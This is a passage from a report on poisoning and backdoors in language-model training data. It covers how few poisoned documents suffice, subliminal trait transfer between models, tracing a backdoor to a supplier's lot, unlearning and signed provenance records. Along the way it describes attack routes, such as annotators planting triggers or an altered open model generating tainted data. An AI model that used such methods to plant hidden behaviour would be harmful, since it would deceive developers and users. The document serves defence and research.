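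Rules that block or limit sources do the most damage to training data in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for the websites of state media. These supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. Outlets under state control accounted for 58.5% of those Uyghur pages, so blocking them would remove about a tenth of the language's pages. In Scottish Gaelic, editorially independent public broadcasters supplied 6.4% of the pages, and a strict limit on each source would discard some of the best text available.

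Honest publishers are also choosing to withhold their pages. Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent publishers starting to refuse crawlers. Applying the 2025 classification to every year accounts for part of the overall increase, but the share still rose from 33% to 82% under the 2022 classification. A developer who respects these refusals and also blocks controlled outlets would have very little state or public-service news left.

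Defences against poisoning may discard unusual text even when its source is acceptable. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes how helping rare groups can conflict with removing poison in the training of classifiers, the programs that sort inputs into categories. Some training methods try to help a classifier with rare groups by first guessing which examples belong to them. These methods have trouble telling rare but legitimate examples from poison, so they may emphasise the poison too. A defence that discards whatever looks odd is likely to discard legitimate examples from the rare groups.

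The least strict rule is to wait before using new sources. The tarpit Nepenthes, for example, appeared in January 2025 and soon attracted press coverage, and the page that ended up in FineWeb dates from early that year. A developer who waited six months before using new pages could have read about Nepenthes and searched for its output. But the resulting model would know less about recent events, and waiting does little against an attacker who is patient or whose text nobody has a reason to investigate. If the rule applies to new websites rather than new pages, an attacker can get around it by buying an old domain or commenting on an established site.

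### Why a percentage cap fails

A developer could limit each source to a share of the training data, such as 0.01%. This is the wrong kind of limit when a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, because the same share allows more documents in a larger dataset. The table shows what one source could contribute under this cap, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. The first two sizes are the smallest and largest datasets in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and the third is the size of FineWeb.

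| Size of dataset | Documents | Allowed from one source at 0.01% | Compared with 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 6 million | 600 | 2.4 times as many |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 26,000 | 104 times as many |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 1.5 million | 6,000 times as many |

As the dataset grows, the cap allows more documents from each source, but the number an attacker needs stays the same. To keep one source below 250 documents in the largest dataset, the developer would have to set the cap below 0.0000017%.

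Capping the number of documents from each website would be simpler. With a limit of 100, an attacker would need three websites to place 250 documents, and with a limit of ten they would need 25. Most small sites would lose little under the limit of 100, since the average domain in the August crawl had about 65 pages. But Wikipedia would shrink to 100 articles unless the developer exempted it, and an exemption would bring back all the difficulties of an allow-list. Attackers can also buy websites cheaply, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains.

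A cap on how much data each source can contribute works better if it applies to whoever controls the websites. The 150 or so Pravda sites would then count as one source. However, the record for a lot of data normally lists the site's address, not who controls it, and investigators had to establish that the Pravda addresses belonged together. Someone who posts one poisoned comment on each of 250 unrelated sites would stay under almost any cap, unless the records also identified the commenter.

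Percentage caps still help against attackers who want to make a model worse in general, because these attackers need to poison a large share of its data.

### Annotators and vendors

Annotators are much better placed to poison a model than anonymous web users. They write or judge the examples that developers use in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and pass through few filters. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have already poisoned instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers.

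Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks it hadn't been trained on. Filtering gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 to 90 examples, which one person could write in a few days.

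Poisoning human feedback appears to be harder. To train on this feedback, a developer has annotators compare pairs of answers, trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. A small share of such comparisons misled the reward model, but the researchers had to poison about 5% of the data before the secret word reliably unlocked harmful answers in the main model. If that result holds for larger datasets, limiting each annotator to 1% of the comparisons would help, because the attack would then take at least five people.

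Public evidence that annotators or vendors have deliberately poisoned training data is scarce, perhaps because a developer who discovered it would have little reason to announce it. In the nearest well-known case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. That was a different kind of sabotage, and records of the data would not have prevented it.

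Before training, a developer could use lot records to limit how many examples each annotator contributes. With a limit of 40, nobody could reach the 50 to 90 examples alone. But the developer would need many more annotators, who are hard to find in fields with few qualified people, such as rare diseases or small languages. The developer would also have to check that nobody had more than one account, which perhaps only the vendor could do.

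Another option is to give the same item to two people and compare their answers. Tonneau and colleagues did this for their propaganda labels, and a third coder had to settle disagreements on 16% of the items that two people had labelled. Those coders were trained and presumably honest, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of sabotage. The method also doubles the work, and it suits labels better than free text, where two good answers can share almost no words.

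For a new vendor, the equivalent of a holding period is a trial delivery, in which the developer inspects the first lots closely before buying more. This might expose a careless vendor, but a dishonest one would send clean data until the inspections became less strict.

### Text written by another model

Developers increasingly use one model to rewrite web pages before training another on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from crude attacks, such as runs of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. The surviving claims then appear in clean prose written by a reputable model, and they could be traced to their source only through a link to the original page.

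A model that generates training data can also pass on its own habits. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, lists of numbers passed on a habit of answering in German. That work built on *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which first demonstrated the effect. The researchers told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists, then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

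The effect extended beyond harmless preferences to harmful behaviour. The researchers generated numbers with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another copy on the rest. That copy gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary open-ended questions, while copies trained on numbers from normal models almost never did.

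The researchers proved a result that helps explain this, and a simplified version is fairly short. Suppose a teacher and a student model start with identical parameters, and training changes the teacher's parameters by a small step $\Delta_T$. The student then takes a small step $\Delta_S$ towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. For a simple measure of error:

$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \alpha \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$

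Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the size of the student's step, and $J$ describes how the outputs on those prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. This argument requires both models to start from the same parameters.

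The experiments fit this, since numbers from one family of models generally had no such effect on another. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which according to their developers started from the same parameters. The results are limited in other ways, because the traits were simple, preferences for some animals didn't transfer in some models, and all the training was fine-tuning on data from a single source. All the published demonstrations are experiments, but an attacker could use the same method by secretly altering a popular open model, using it to produce a useful set of maths problems and offering the set to people who fine-tune the original.

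A lot record could help considerably here, because the danger depends on where the text came from, which can't be determined from the text itself. If the record lists the generating model and the model it derives from, a developer can refuse text from models related to the one they are training. The record should also include a hash of the generator's parameters, since an altered copy of Qwen3-8B could still be called Qwen3-8B. Developers who followed this rule would lose the convenience of generating data with their own models, as many do now. The rule also wouldn't stop poison written in plain words, which any model can learn.

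### Testing each source by leaving it out

All these rules require a developer to know that a delivery came from the source in its record. Stokes and England addressed this with signed records for data and software. If an outsider alters a dataset or sends one in a trusted vendor's name, the signature doesn't match. But the method assumes that whoever signs the data is honest and has good data to sign. A developer can therefore use signatures to enforce an allow-list, but not to decide who should be on it.

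Baracaldo and colleagues tried to answer that question from the data itself, by dropping any source whose removal improved the model. Their small simulation, described earlier, assumed that any of the data might be bad. In their main experiments, they instead judged each source using a small set of examples that the developer knows to be good.

The researchers simulated a network of devices that sent data to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In the first experiment, 1,000 data points came from ten honest devices and two compromised ones, which supplied 200 poisoned points between them. The attacker took genuine points, switched their labels and moved them towards the other class. The researchers compared their method with an improved form of an older one that judges data points without regard to their source. They measured accuracy on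 5,000 clean points and averaged the results of 20 runs.

Without any defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20%. The new method needed at least 120 known-good examples before it did better than no defence. With 280, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained only on honest data, while the older method did poorly throughout.

The team then varied the share of compromised devices. These are some of the results when each device supplied 50 data points:

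| Devices compromised | Honest data only | No defence | Testing by source | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. Testing by source helped most when the attacker controlled a substantial minority of the devices. When the attacker controlled only 10%, it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it mistakenly excluded devices the attacker didn't control. The researchers warn that such mistakes are harmful and that defenders need to choose the amount of data in each group carefully.

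A second experiment used pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 4, with 120 training points and a different attack. The method was already useful when given 90 known-good examples and nearly perfect when given 150. The older method needed 120 to be useful.

These results depend on several assumptions that favoured the defender. Nobody could forge the records of origin. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest ones sent none, whereas almost all the posts on a forum with one malicious member are honest. The method also treats sources as independent, and the researchers left collusion between them for later work. Finally, the attacker wanted to make the classifier less accurate, which is what the test measured.

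The method is much harder to use on large language models. Even if a developer could afford to retrain the model without each source in turn, the results would probably be useless, because removing 250 documents from hundreds of millions would change ordinary test scores by less than the random variation between two training runs.

Baracaldo and colleagues suggested a variant that may be more practical, in which the developer trains a model on trusted data, adds one suspect source, and checks whether the model gets worse. For a language model, this could mean fine-tuning a small model on one vendor's batch of data and then examining its behaviour. The fixed-number result suggests that a small model might learn the same simple backdoor from that batch as a large one, which would help the defender.

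The tester would still have to find the trigger, because without it the small model would seem normal too. The test is also less reliable for the more dangerous attacks. Hu and colleagues found that their largest model was the most vulnerable to a backdoor that ran harmful commands, so a small model could pass the test while a large one trained on the same data could still learn the backdoor.

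## Can a poisoned lot be found and withdrawn after training?

Suppose a poisoned lot gets past all these checks. The developer releases a model trained on it, and some months later a user reports that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer now has an example of the harm, which they didn't have before training. But they still have to trace the insecure code to one lot among thousands, and then remove that lot's effect from the model.

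### Start with the trigger

The easiest method is to work out the trigger and search for it. The developer can delete words from the reported prompt, a few at a time, and see when the bad answer stops. If the trigger is an odd phrase, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an ordinary text search of the training data would find all 250 poisoned documents, and their records would show which lots they came from.

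Searching the training data for the trigger fails when the trigger is common, such as a politician's name, because the search would return far too many clean documents. It also requires the developer to have kept the training data, as do nearly all the methods below.

### Ruling out the innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built what they believe was the first system for tracing a neural network's error to the poisoned examples that caused it. They worked with image and malware classifiers. Because one poisoned example hardly changes a classifier, they looked for large groups of examples they could rule out rather than trying to measure each example's contribution to the error.

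The system starts with one input and the wrong label that the model gave it. It then works in rounds:

1. For each training example, it calculates how the parameters in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to have no opinion about that example.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters, so that examples with similar effects on the parameters end up together.
3. For each cluster, it briefly retrains a copy of the model to have no opinion about that cluster while still doing well on everything else. This is a cheap imitation of training without the cluster.
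4. If the copy is still at least as confident in the wrong label, the cluster is innocent. The system discards it and starts again with what is left.

Step 4 can be written as a formula. Let $F$ be the original model, $F^{-}$ the copy that has forgotten a cluster, $x_a$ the input and $y_a$ the wrong label. The loss $\ell$ is low when a model is confident in a label. The cluster is innocent if:

$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \geq \ell(F^{-}(x_a), y_a)$

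In one test on small photographs, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after unlearning a clean cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues tested the system on nine combinations of attack and dataset, tracing 1,000 errors in each. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The system could also detect errors that weren't caused by poisoning. In those cases, making the model forget either cluster of training examples changed the wrong answer, so the system couldn't rule out either cluster and stopped.

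The researchers then tried to defeat their own system, for example by planting harmless examples between the clean and poisoned clusters. In a face recognition test, adding 10,000 of these lowered the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned to 94%, but also made the attack fail about 80% of the time.

In several of these tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned. The system did much worse when Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested it on code-completion models with 20 poisoned files hidden among 80,000 clean ones (140 for one attack that needs more). Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, it missed 17% to 89% of the poison. Gao and colleagues say clustering fails here because attackers write the poisoned code to look harmless.

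### Looking for similar text

CodeTracer looks for training files that resemble the bad output, without using the model's parameters. A separate language model first describes the flaw in the insecure code in general terms, so that renamed variables or a different layout won't hide it. A program for comparing code then picks out the 500 most similar training files, and the language model checks each one for the same flaw.

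CodeTracer, which traces a bad completion back to poisoned training files, missed at most 3% of those files. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents, and the method still worked with eight million clean files. After the researchers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

It was less reliable for assigning blame. In one test it flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That error rate is tiny, but there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Lot records would help if the poisoned files all came from one supplier. If the 80,000 files came from 800 suppliers, the 40 false alarms would be spread thinly among them, and one supplier with 20 flagged files would stand out. No supplier would stand out if the attacker had planted one file with each of 20 suppliers.

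*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that allows a wider search by finding exact matches between a model's answer and its training data. The tool was built for the Allen Institute's open models. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up any passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. From each point in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch of text that also appears in the training data. It then keeps the longest and rarest matches and fetches up to ten documents for each. Searching 3.2 billion documents takes about four and a half seconds.

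Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from any one page. The tool is also likely to miss documents that did cause an answer. The gibberish backdoor, for example, makes a model produce new random text, which would match nothing in the training data for more than a few tokens. The tool would work better if the developer searched its index for the trigger instead of the answer.

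Small changes can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source. Each new name broke the code into short pieces that many files shared.

All of these tools work only if the poisoned data resembles the harmful behaviour it causes, so they would have missed the number lists that taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer in German.

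### Estimating which examples mattered

Data attribution tries to measure cause directly. The obvious way would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is impossible with hundreds of millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example $z$ and a behaviour $z'$, such as a bad answer to a particular prompt, the score is:

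$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$

Here the gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the model's error on $z$ responds to small changes in each parameter, and $\nabla L(z')$ does the same for the bad answer. If the two gradients point the same way, learning $z$ also helped the model learn the bad answer. The matrix $H$ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. It has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that is about 170 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use approximations.

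For years people tested these approximations on pretrained language models without knowing which examples were responsible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set up a fairer test. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it must have learned the pattern from those sentences. They could then check how many of an approximation's ten highest-scoring examples were among them.

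With the largest training set, of 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences like "There are few cars", 86% of the best method's top ten results were correct. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", 30% were correct, compared with 100% for a plain keyword search. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, no method did better than 35%. Many of the high-scoring sentences mentioned the city or the country but not both.

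Those scores came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the method needed that comparison for two of the four patterns. Someone investigating a backdoor could similarly compare the bad answer with the answer the model gives without the trigger.

Results for poisoned fine-tuning data are better, at least in small sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 examples, 250 of which carried a trigger. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones. A new method that uses the model's internal representations of the text identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

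The results of tracing also depend on what the developer measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) mixed two kinds of faulty example into the training data, one with wrong answers and one with reasoning that didn't fit the answer. The description of the model's behaviour that worked best for one kind was wrong for the other. A developer who looks for what caused the final answer may therefore miss examples that damaged the reasoning.

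It is also unclear whether influence scores are worth using. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Overall, attribution looks usable for fine-tuning sets of a few thousand to a few million examples, but none of these tests traced a backdoor to a few hundred documents in a full pretraining set.

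### A model that names its dataset

A developer could also prepare for the search during training. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. The model sees each training example in two forms, one normal and one with a special marker before the prompt and a tag for the dataset after the answer. When a developer later puts the marker before a prompt, the model answers and adds a dataset tag.

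The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets, then used a fifth for reinforcement learning. The models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. This also worked with much finer divisions, including 199 separate tags for the invented authors in one dataset.

A separate classifier with only a billion parameters did slightly better than DebugLM on the main test (about 98%) just by reading the text. The five datasets ranged from medical questions to biographies of invented people, so a classifier could guess the source from the subject. DebugLM may have partly relied on the subject too. However, it stayed accurate when Mo and colleagues restricted the answers to a single letter, which left text-matching methods with almost no text to compare.

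The method's main tests involved no poisoned data. It may still work on a poisoned lot, because if only that lot pairs the trigger with the bad answer, the model should learn to connect the answer with the lot's tag. But a pretraining set might have 2,600 lots of similar web text, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. The method can't help with models that are already trained, and an attacker could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

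DebugLM also conflicts with Clarke and colleagues' advice to keep marks of origin out of the training text. Its debug marker is in effect a deliberate backdoor. A developer would have to weigh the value of the tags against the risk of teaching the model to behave differently for each source.

### A search by halves

If attribution gives no clear answer, the developer can look for the poisoned lot with a series of test training runs. The figures here are this report's own calculations, and they assume a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus from the earlier discussion of lot size, which has 260 billion tokens in 2,600 lots.

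Suppose first that all the poison is in one lot. The developer trains a small model on half of the lots and tries the trigger. If the bad behaviour appears, the poisoned lot is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. The developer then divides the guilty half in two and repeats the test. The number of test trainings is at most:

$\lceil \log_2 2600 \rceil = 12$

The computing power that a training run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The first test uses half of the corpus, the second a quarter, and so on, so all 12 together process about as much text as the original run did. If a model with 600 million parameters can stand in for the large one, the total cost as a share of the original is:

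$\dfrac{0.6}{13} \times \left(\dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{1}{4} + \dfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) \approx 0.05$

The search would take about 5% of the computing power used in the original training. That is low enough to be interesting, but it relies on several untested assumptions.

The first concerns the small model. Souly and colleagues trained their models of this size on between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Only two of the 12 tests would fall within that range:

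| Test | Lots used | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 130 billion | 217 |
| 2 | 650 | 65 billion | 108 |
| 3 | 325 | 32.5 billion | 54 |
| 4 | 162 | 16.2 billion | 27 |
| 5 | 81 | 8.1 billion | 14 |
| 6 | 41 | 4.1 billion | 7 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.1 billion | 0.2 |

In the first test, a small model would train on far more text than is usual for its size, and the poison's effect might fade among the clean documents. In the last few tests, the model would train on too little text to produce sensible sentences, so a gibberish backdoor would be hard to notice. The developer could avoid this by starting the later tests from a small working model that they trust to be clean. Souly and colleagues had some success planting a backdoor this way when they resumed training Pythia.

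A small model also has to be capable of the bad behaviour. If it can't write working code, tests can't show whether it has learned to write insecure code. Hu and colleagues' results are discouraging here, since in one comparison their middle-sized model was far more vulnerable than either the smaller or the larger one.

A test can also give a wrong result by chance, and one wrong result sends the search in the wrong direction. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 12 are right is 54%. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 92%, provided the errors are independent, but would also raise the compute needed to about 14% of that used in the original run.

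### When the poison is in two lots

The search can also fail when every test works properly. Suppose the attacker divided the 250 poisoned documents evenly between two lots, and the developer's first split happens to put those lots in different halves, leaving 125 poisoned documents in each. In the pretraining experiments, 250 were enough and 100 were not, and nobody tried 125. If 125 is too few, the first test finds no sign of poisoning, and the developer concludes that the poison must be in the other half. Every later test also finds nothing. After 12 tests the developer is left with one lot, which they have never tested and which is almost certainly clean.

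This problem arises because, as Shan and colleagues noted, part of a set of poisoned data is unlikely to reproduce the behaviour. Their system is less prone to it because it groups examples by their effect on the model, so poison from two suppliers should end up in the same cluster.

A developer who searches by lots can train on both halves each time, which doubles the training cost to about 9%. If neither half shows the behaviour, the poison is probably split between them, and the developer can shuffle the lots and divide them again. Two poisoned lots will land in the same half about half the time. If there are ten and the behaviour needs all of them, the chance that they land together is one in 512, and the method is useless against an attacker who used 250 websites.

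Before accusing anyone, the developer should also train one test model on the suspect lot together with clean data, and another on the clean data alone. Even a correct result can lead the developer to blame an honest supplier. Shan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both warn that somebody could invent or engineer a bad answer for this purpose, and both recommend that a person review the evidence.

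### Training again without the lot

Once the developer knows which lot is responsible, the surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without that lot or any rewritten or summarised versions of its documents. For a large model, this can cost many millions of dollars and take months, during which the old model either stays in use or goes offline.

Retraining works only if the developer has found nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough to undo the damage. A backdoor could survive for the same reason. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the developer removed 80% of them, 500 would remain, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create one.

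The best argument for lot records may be that they let a developer withdraw poisoned documents that nobody has identified. Attribution methods usually find some of the poisoned documents and miss others. If the ones they find all come from one lot, the developer can withdraw the whole lot.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a poisoned lot entered the training run at a known point, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint before it and continue training without the lot. This takes fairly little compute when the poison was in the fine-tuning data, because the pretrained model is unaffected. Going back to a checkpoint rarely helps with pretraining data, because developers shuffle the documents. A lot of 100,000 documents would be spread through the entire run, and some of them would almost certainly come before the first checkpoint.

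A developer could make withdrawal easier by training on the least trusted lots last. But poison at the end of a run would have no clean training after it to weaken the backdoor, so this order could also make the attack stronger.

A developer can also plan ahead by using SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models then vote on every answer. To withdraw a lot, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that takes about 5% as much computation as the original training.

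Training a separate model on each shard might also prevent some attacks. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered over 20 shards, each model would see about 12 of them, far fewer than the number that worked in the experiments. If they were all in one shard, the other 19 models could outvote the poisoned one. But scattered poison would affect every shard, so removing it completely would mean retraining all 20 models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model, and all 20 have to run to produce each word, so the method is much more practical for small classifiers.

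### Does unlearning work?

Unlearning is meant to give the same result as retraining without the poisoned data, but with much less computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods. Some continue training the model on the clean data. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the poisoned examples, so the model gets worse at predicting them. Others reset the last few layers of the model and train those again.

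The conditions favoured the defender, because the researchers gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. They tested an image classifier and GPT-2, an old language model with 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In the main tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the training data.

No method removed every kind of poison. In one test, 750 poisoned pictures meant to make an image classifier less accurate in general lowered its accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining without them raised it to 89.2%, and continued training on clean pictures raised it to 87.7%. Resetting the last layers lowered it to 49.9%, and gradient ascent left the model no better than guessing. Continued training was the best alternative to retraining in this test, but it usually failed against attacks aimed at a particular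 picture, and none of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed its backdoor.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common check on unlearning is misleading. It tests whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them, and by that standard most of the methods had worked. For a more sensitive test, the researchers had added faint random noise to some examples before training and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they could still detect that noise in the model's responses to the original examples.

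Attempts to remove the effect of poisoned examples after training may fail for two suggested reasons, both checked on simpler models. First, poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the removal method is allowed. Second, poisoned examples move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back.

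This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who almost eliminated a backdoor with clean examples. But they had no limit on computing power, and they used a different attack on a much larger model. Clean training may eventually remove some backdoors and barely affect others.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a more hopeful result for selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely connected with the unwanted data. The method removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues included it among their eight methods, and it did not remove their targeted attack. A survey by Hohensinner and colleagues also found no general way to erase data from a trained language model.

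A developer may still need a temporary fix during retraining. If they run the model on their own computers, they can block prompts that contain the trigger. They can also train the model against the bad behaviour, which weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Mo and colleagues also trained their DebugLM models to refuse questions related to a dataset when its tag appears in the prompt. The models refused nearly all questions about the named dataset and hardly any others. All three methods hide the behaviour without removing what the model learned, and a slightly different trigger might get past them.

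### Copies and descendants

By this time, other people may have downloaded the model, fine-tuned it or used it to write training data, any of which could spread the effects of the poisoning. Tracing forward has to cover all of these people as well as the other buyers of the lot.

Fine-tuned copies of a poisoned model start from its tainted parameters, and later clean training may not have removed the backdoor, so the owner of each copy has to test it with the trigger. If the backdoor still works and a repaired version of the original model exists, the owner can repeat their fine-tuning on that version. This is usually practical if they kept their data.

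Models trained on the tainted model's output are harder to find. Suppose a firm trains model M on the poisoned lot B-4, then uses M to write a set of maths problems, which it sells as lot M-9. A second firm trains model N on M-9. None of the documents in B-4 appear in M-9, so searching M-9 for their hashes would find nothing. Investigators can trace the link only if the record for M-9 names the model that wrote it and the record for M lists its training lots. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that biases and private data can pass from one model to another in this way.

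It is less clear how often a backdoor would spread to models trained on the tainted model's answers. When nobody uses the trigger, those answers look normal and may contain nothing harmful to learn. But experiments by Cloud and colleagues show that hidden traits can still pass between models that started from the same parameters, so a developer who traces a poisoned lot forward should look first at models from the same family.

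Nobody can recall model weights that other people have downloaded. The publisher can delete the files from its own page and post a warning, but copies on other sites and private computers will remain. Even in food, where the goods are physical and shops know their suppliers, some of the contaminated applesauce stayed on shelves after the recall. People who downloaded a model may have left no name or address, and a hash of the original files won't identify a fine-tuned or compressed version.

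The publisher has to decide whether to reveal the trigger in the warning. If it does, owners of copies can test them, but anyone else can use the trigger to attack unfixed copies. If it doesn't, owners know only that their model came from a tainted one, and have to decide from that alone whether to stop using it.

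## What would make suppliers keep true records?

A developer can withdraw a poisoned lot only if the lot's record is true, and the supplier who wrote it may have a reason to falsify it. Spanghero held invoices showing that it had bought horse meat, but its customer saw only the invoices for beef. A developer can look for evidence that doesn't rely on the supplier's word, or can try to leave the supplier worse off for lying than for being honest.

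### Signatures and logs

A supplier signs a file digitally by using a secret key to compute a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. C2PA, an industry coalition whose standard attaches signed histories to photos and videos, describes how to do this for training data in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The supplier lists the dataset's files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it. The supplier keeps the manifest in a separate file because text datasets have no place to embed it. A manifest can also name ingredients, which for a fine-tuned model would be the original model and the fine-tuning data.

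C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions of a dataset, because an attacker could do damage just by moving examples from one portion to another or reordering them. Its published example has only one video in each portion.

The guidance goes too far in suggesting that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions". That follows only if the data was clean when the supplier signed it, and Spanghero could have signed all its false labels. A thief could also steal the supplier's key, or the supplier could sign only part of what it delivered. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that when a model's weights are signed but the templates and settings files around them are not, as is common, an attacker could use the unsigned files to change how the model behaved. Signing the whole release would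 have prevented the attack. For a dataset, the manifest would also need to cover the labels, the mixing proportions and the processing programs as well as the text.

One way to prevent false entries is to have the training platform write the record. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype, users upload data and settings but can't run their own code. A fixed program trains the model, computes the hashes and signs the result, so users can't change the record during the process. This means the prototype can handle only pre-approved classification and regression tasks, and it still depends on the user to upload clean data.

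A signature alone doesn't show when the supplier signed. If a supplier heard that lot A-17 was under suspicion, it could sign a new record naming a different source. An append-only log prevents this, because nobody can alter its old entries. *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore, a signing service for software that ties each signature to a login identity and logs both. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a program, installed in developers' systems, that sends signed entries to a log during data processing and training. In Dahme's design for sound recordings, each stage signs its output before the next one uses it.

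A log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones, but it still helps because suppliers must decide what to lie about before they know which batch of data an investigator will ask about.

### Proving what a model trained on

A developer is also a supplier to every firm that builds on its model, and it could publish a signed list of training data that leaves out embarrassing data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an auditor could detect this. The developer gives its data, code and checkpoints to the auditor, who runs three kinds of check.

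1. The auditor recomputes the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer must derive it from the dataset itself:

$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big)$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents and $r$ is a random number the developer chooses. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a false dataset that fits the finished model.

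2. The auditor checks whether the model briefly memorised the data it was supposed to have just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the measure is:

$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$

If the developer really trained on $d$ just before that checkpoint, $M$ should jump there. Testing 1% of the documents is enough.

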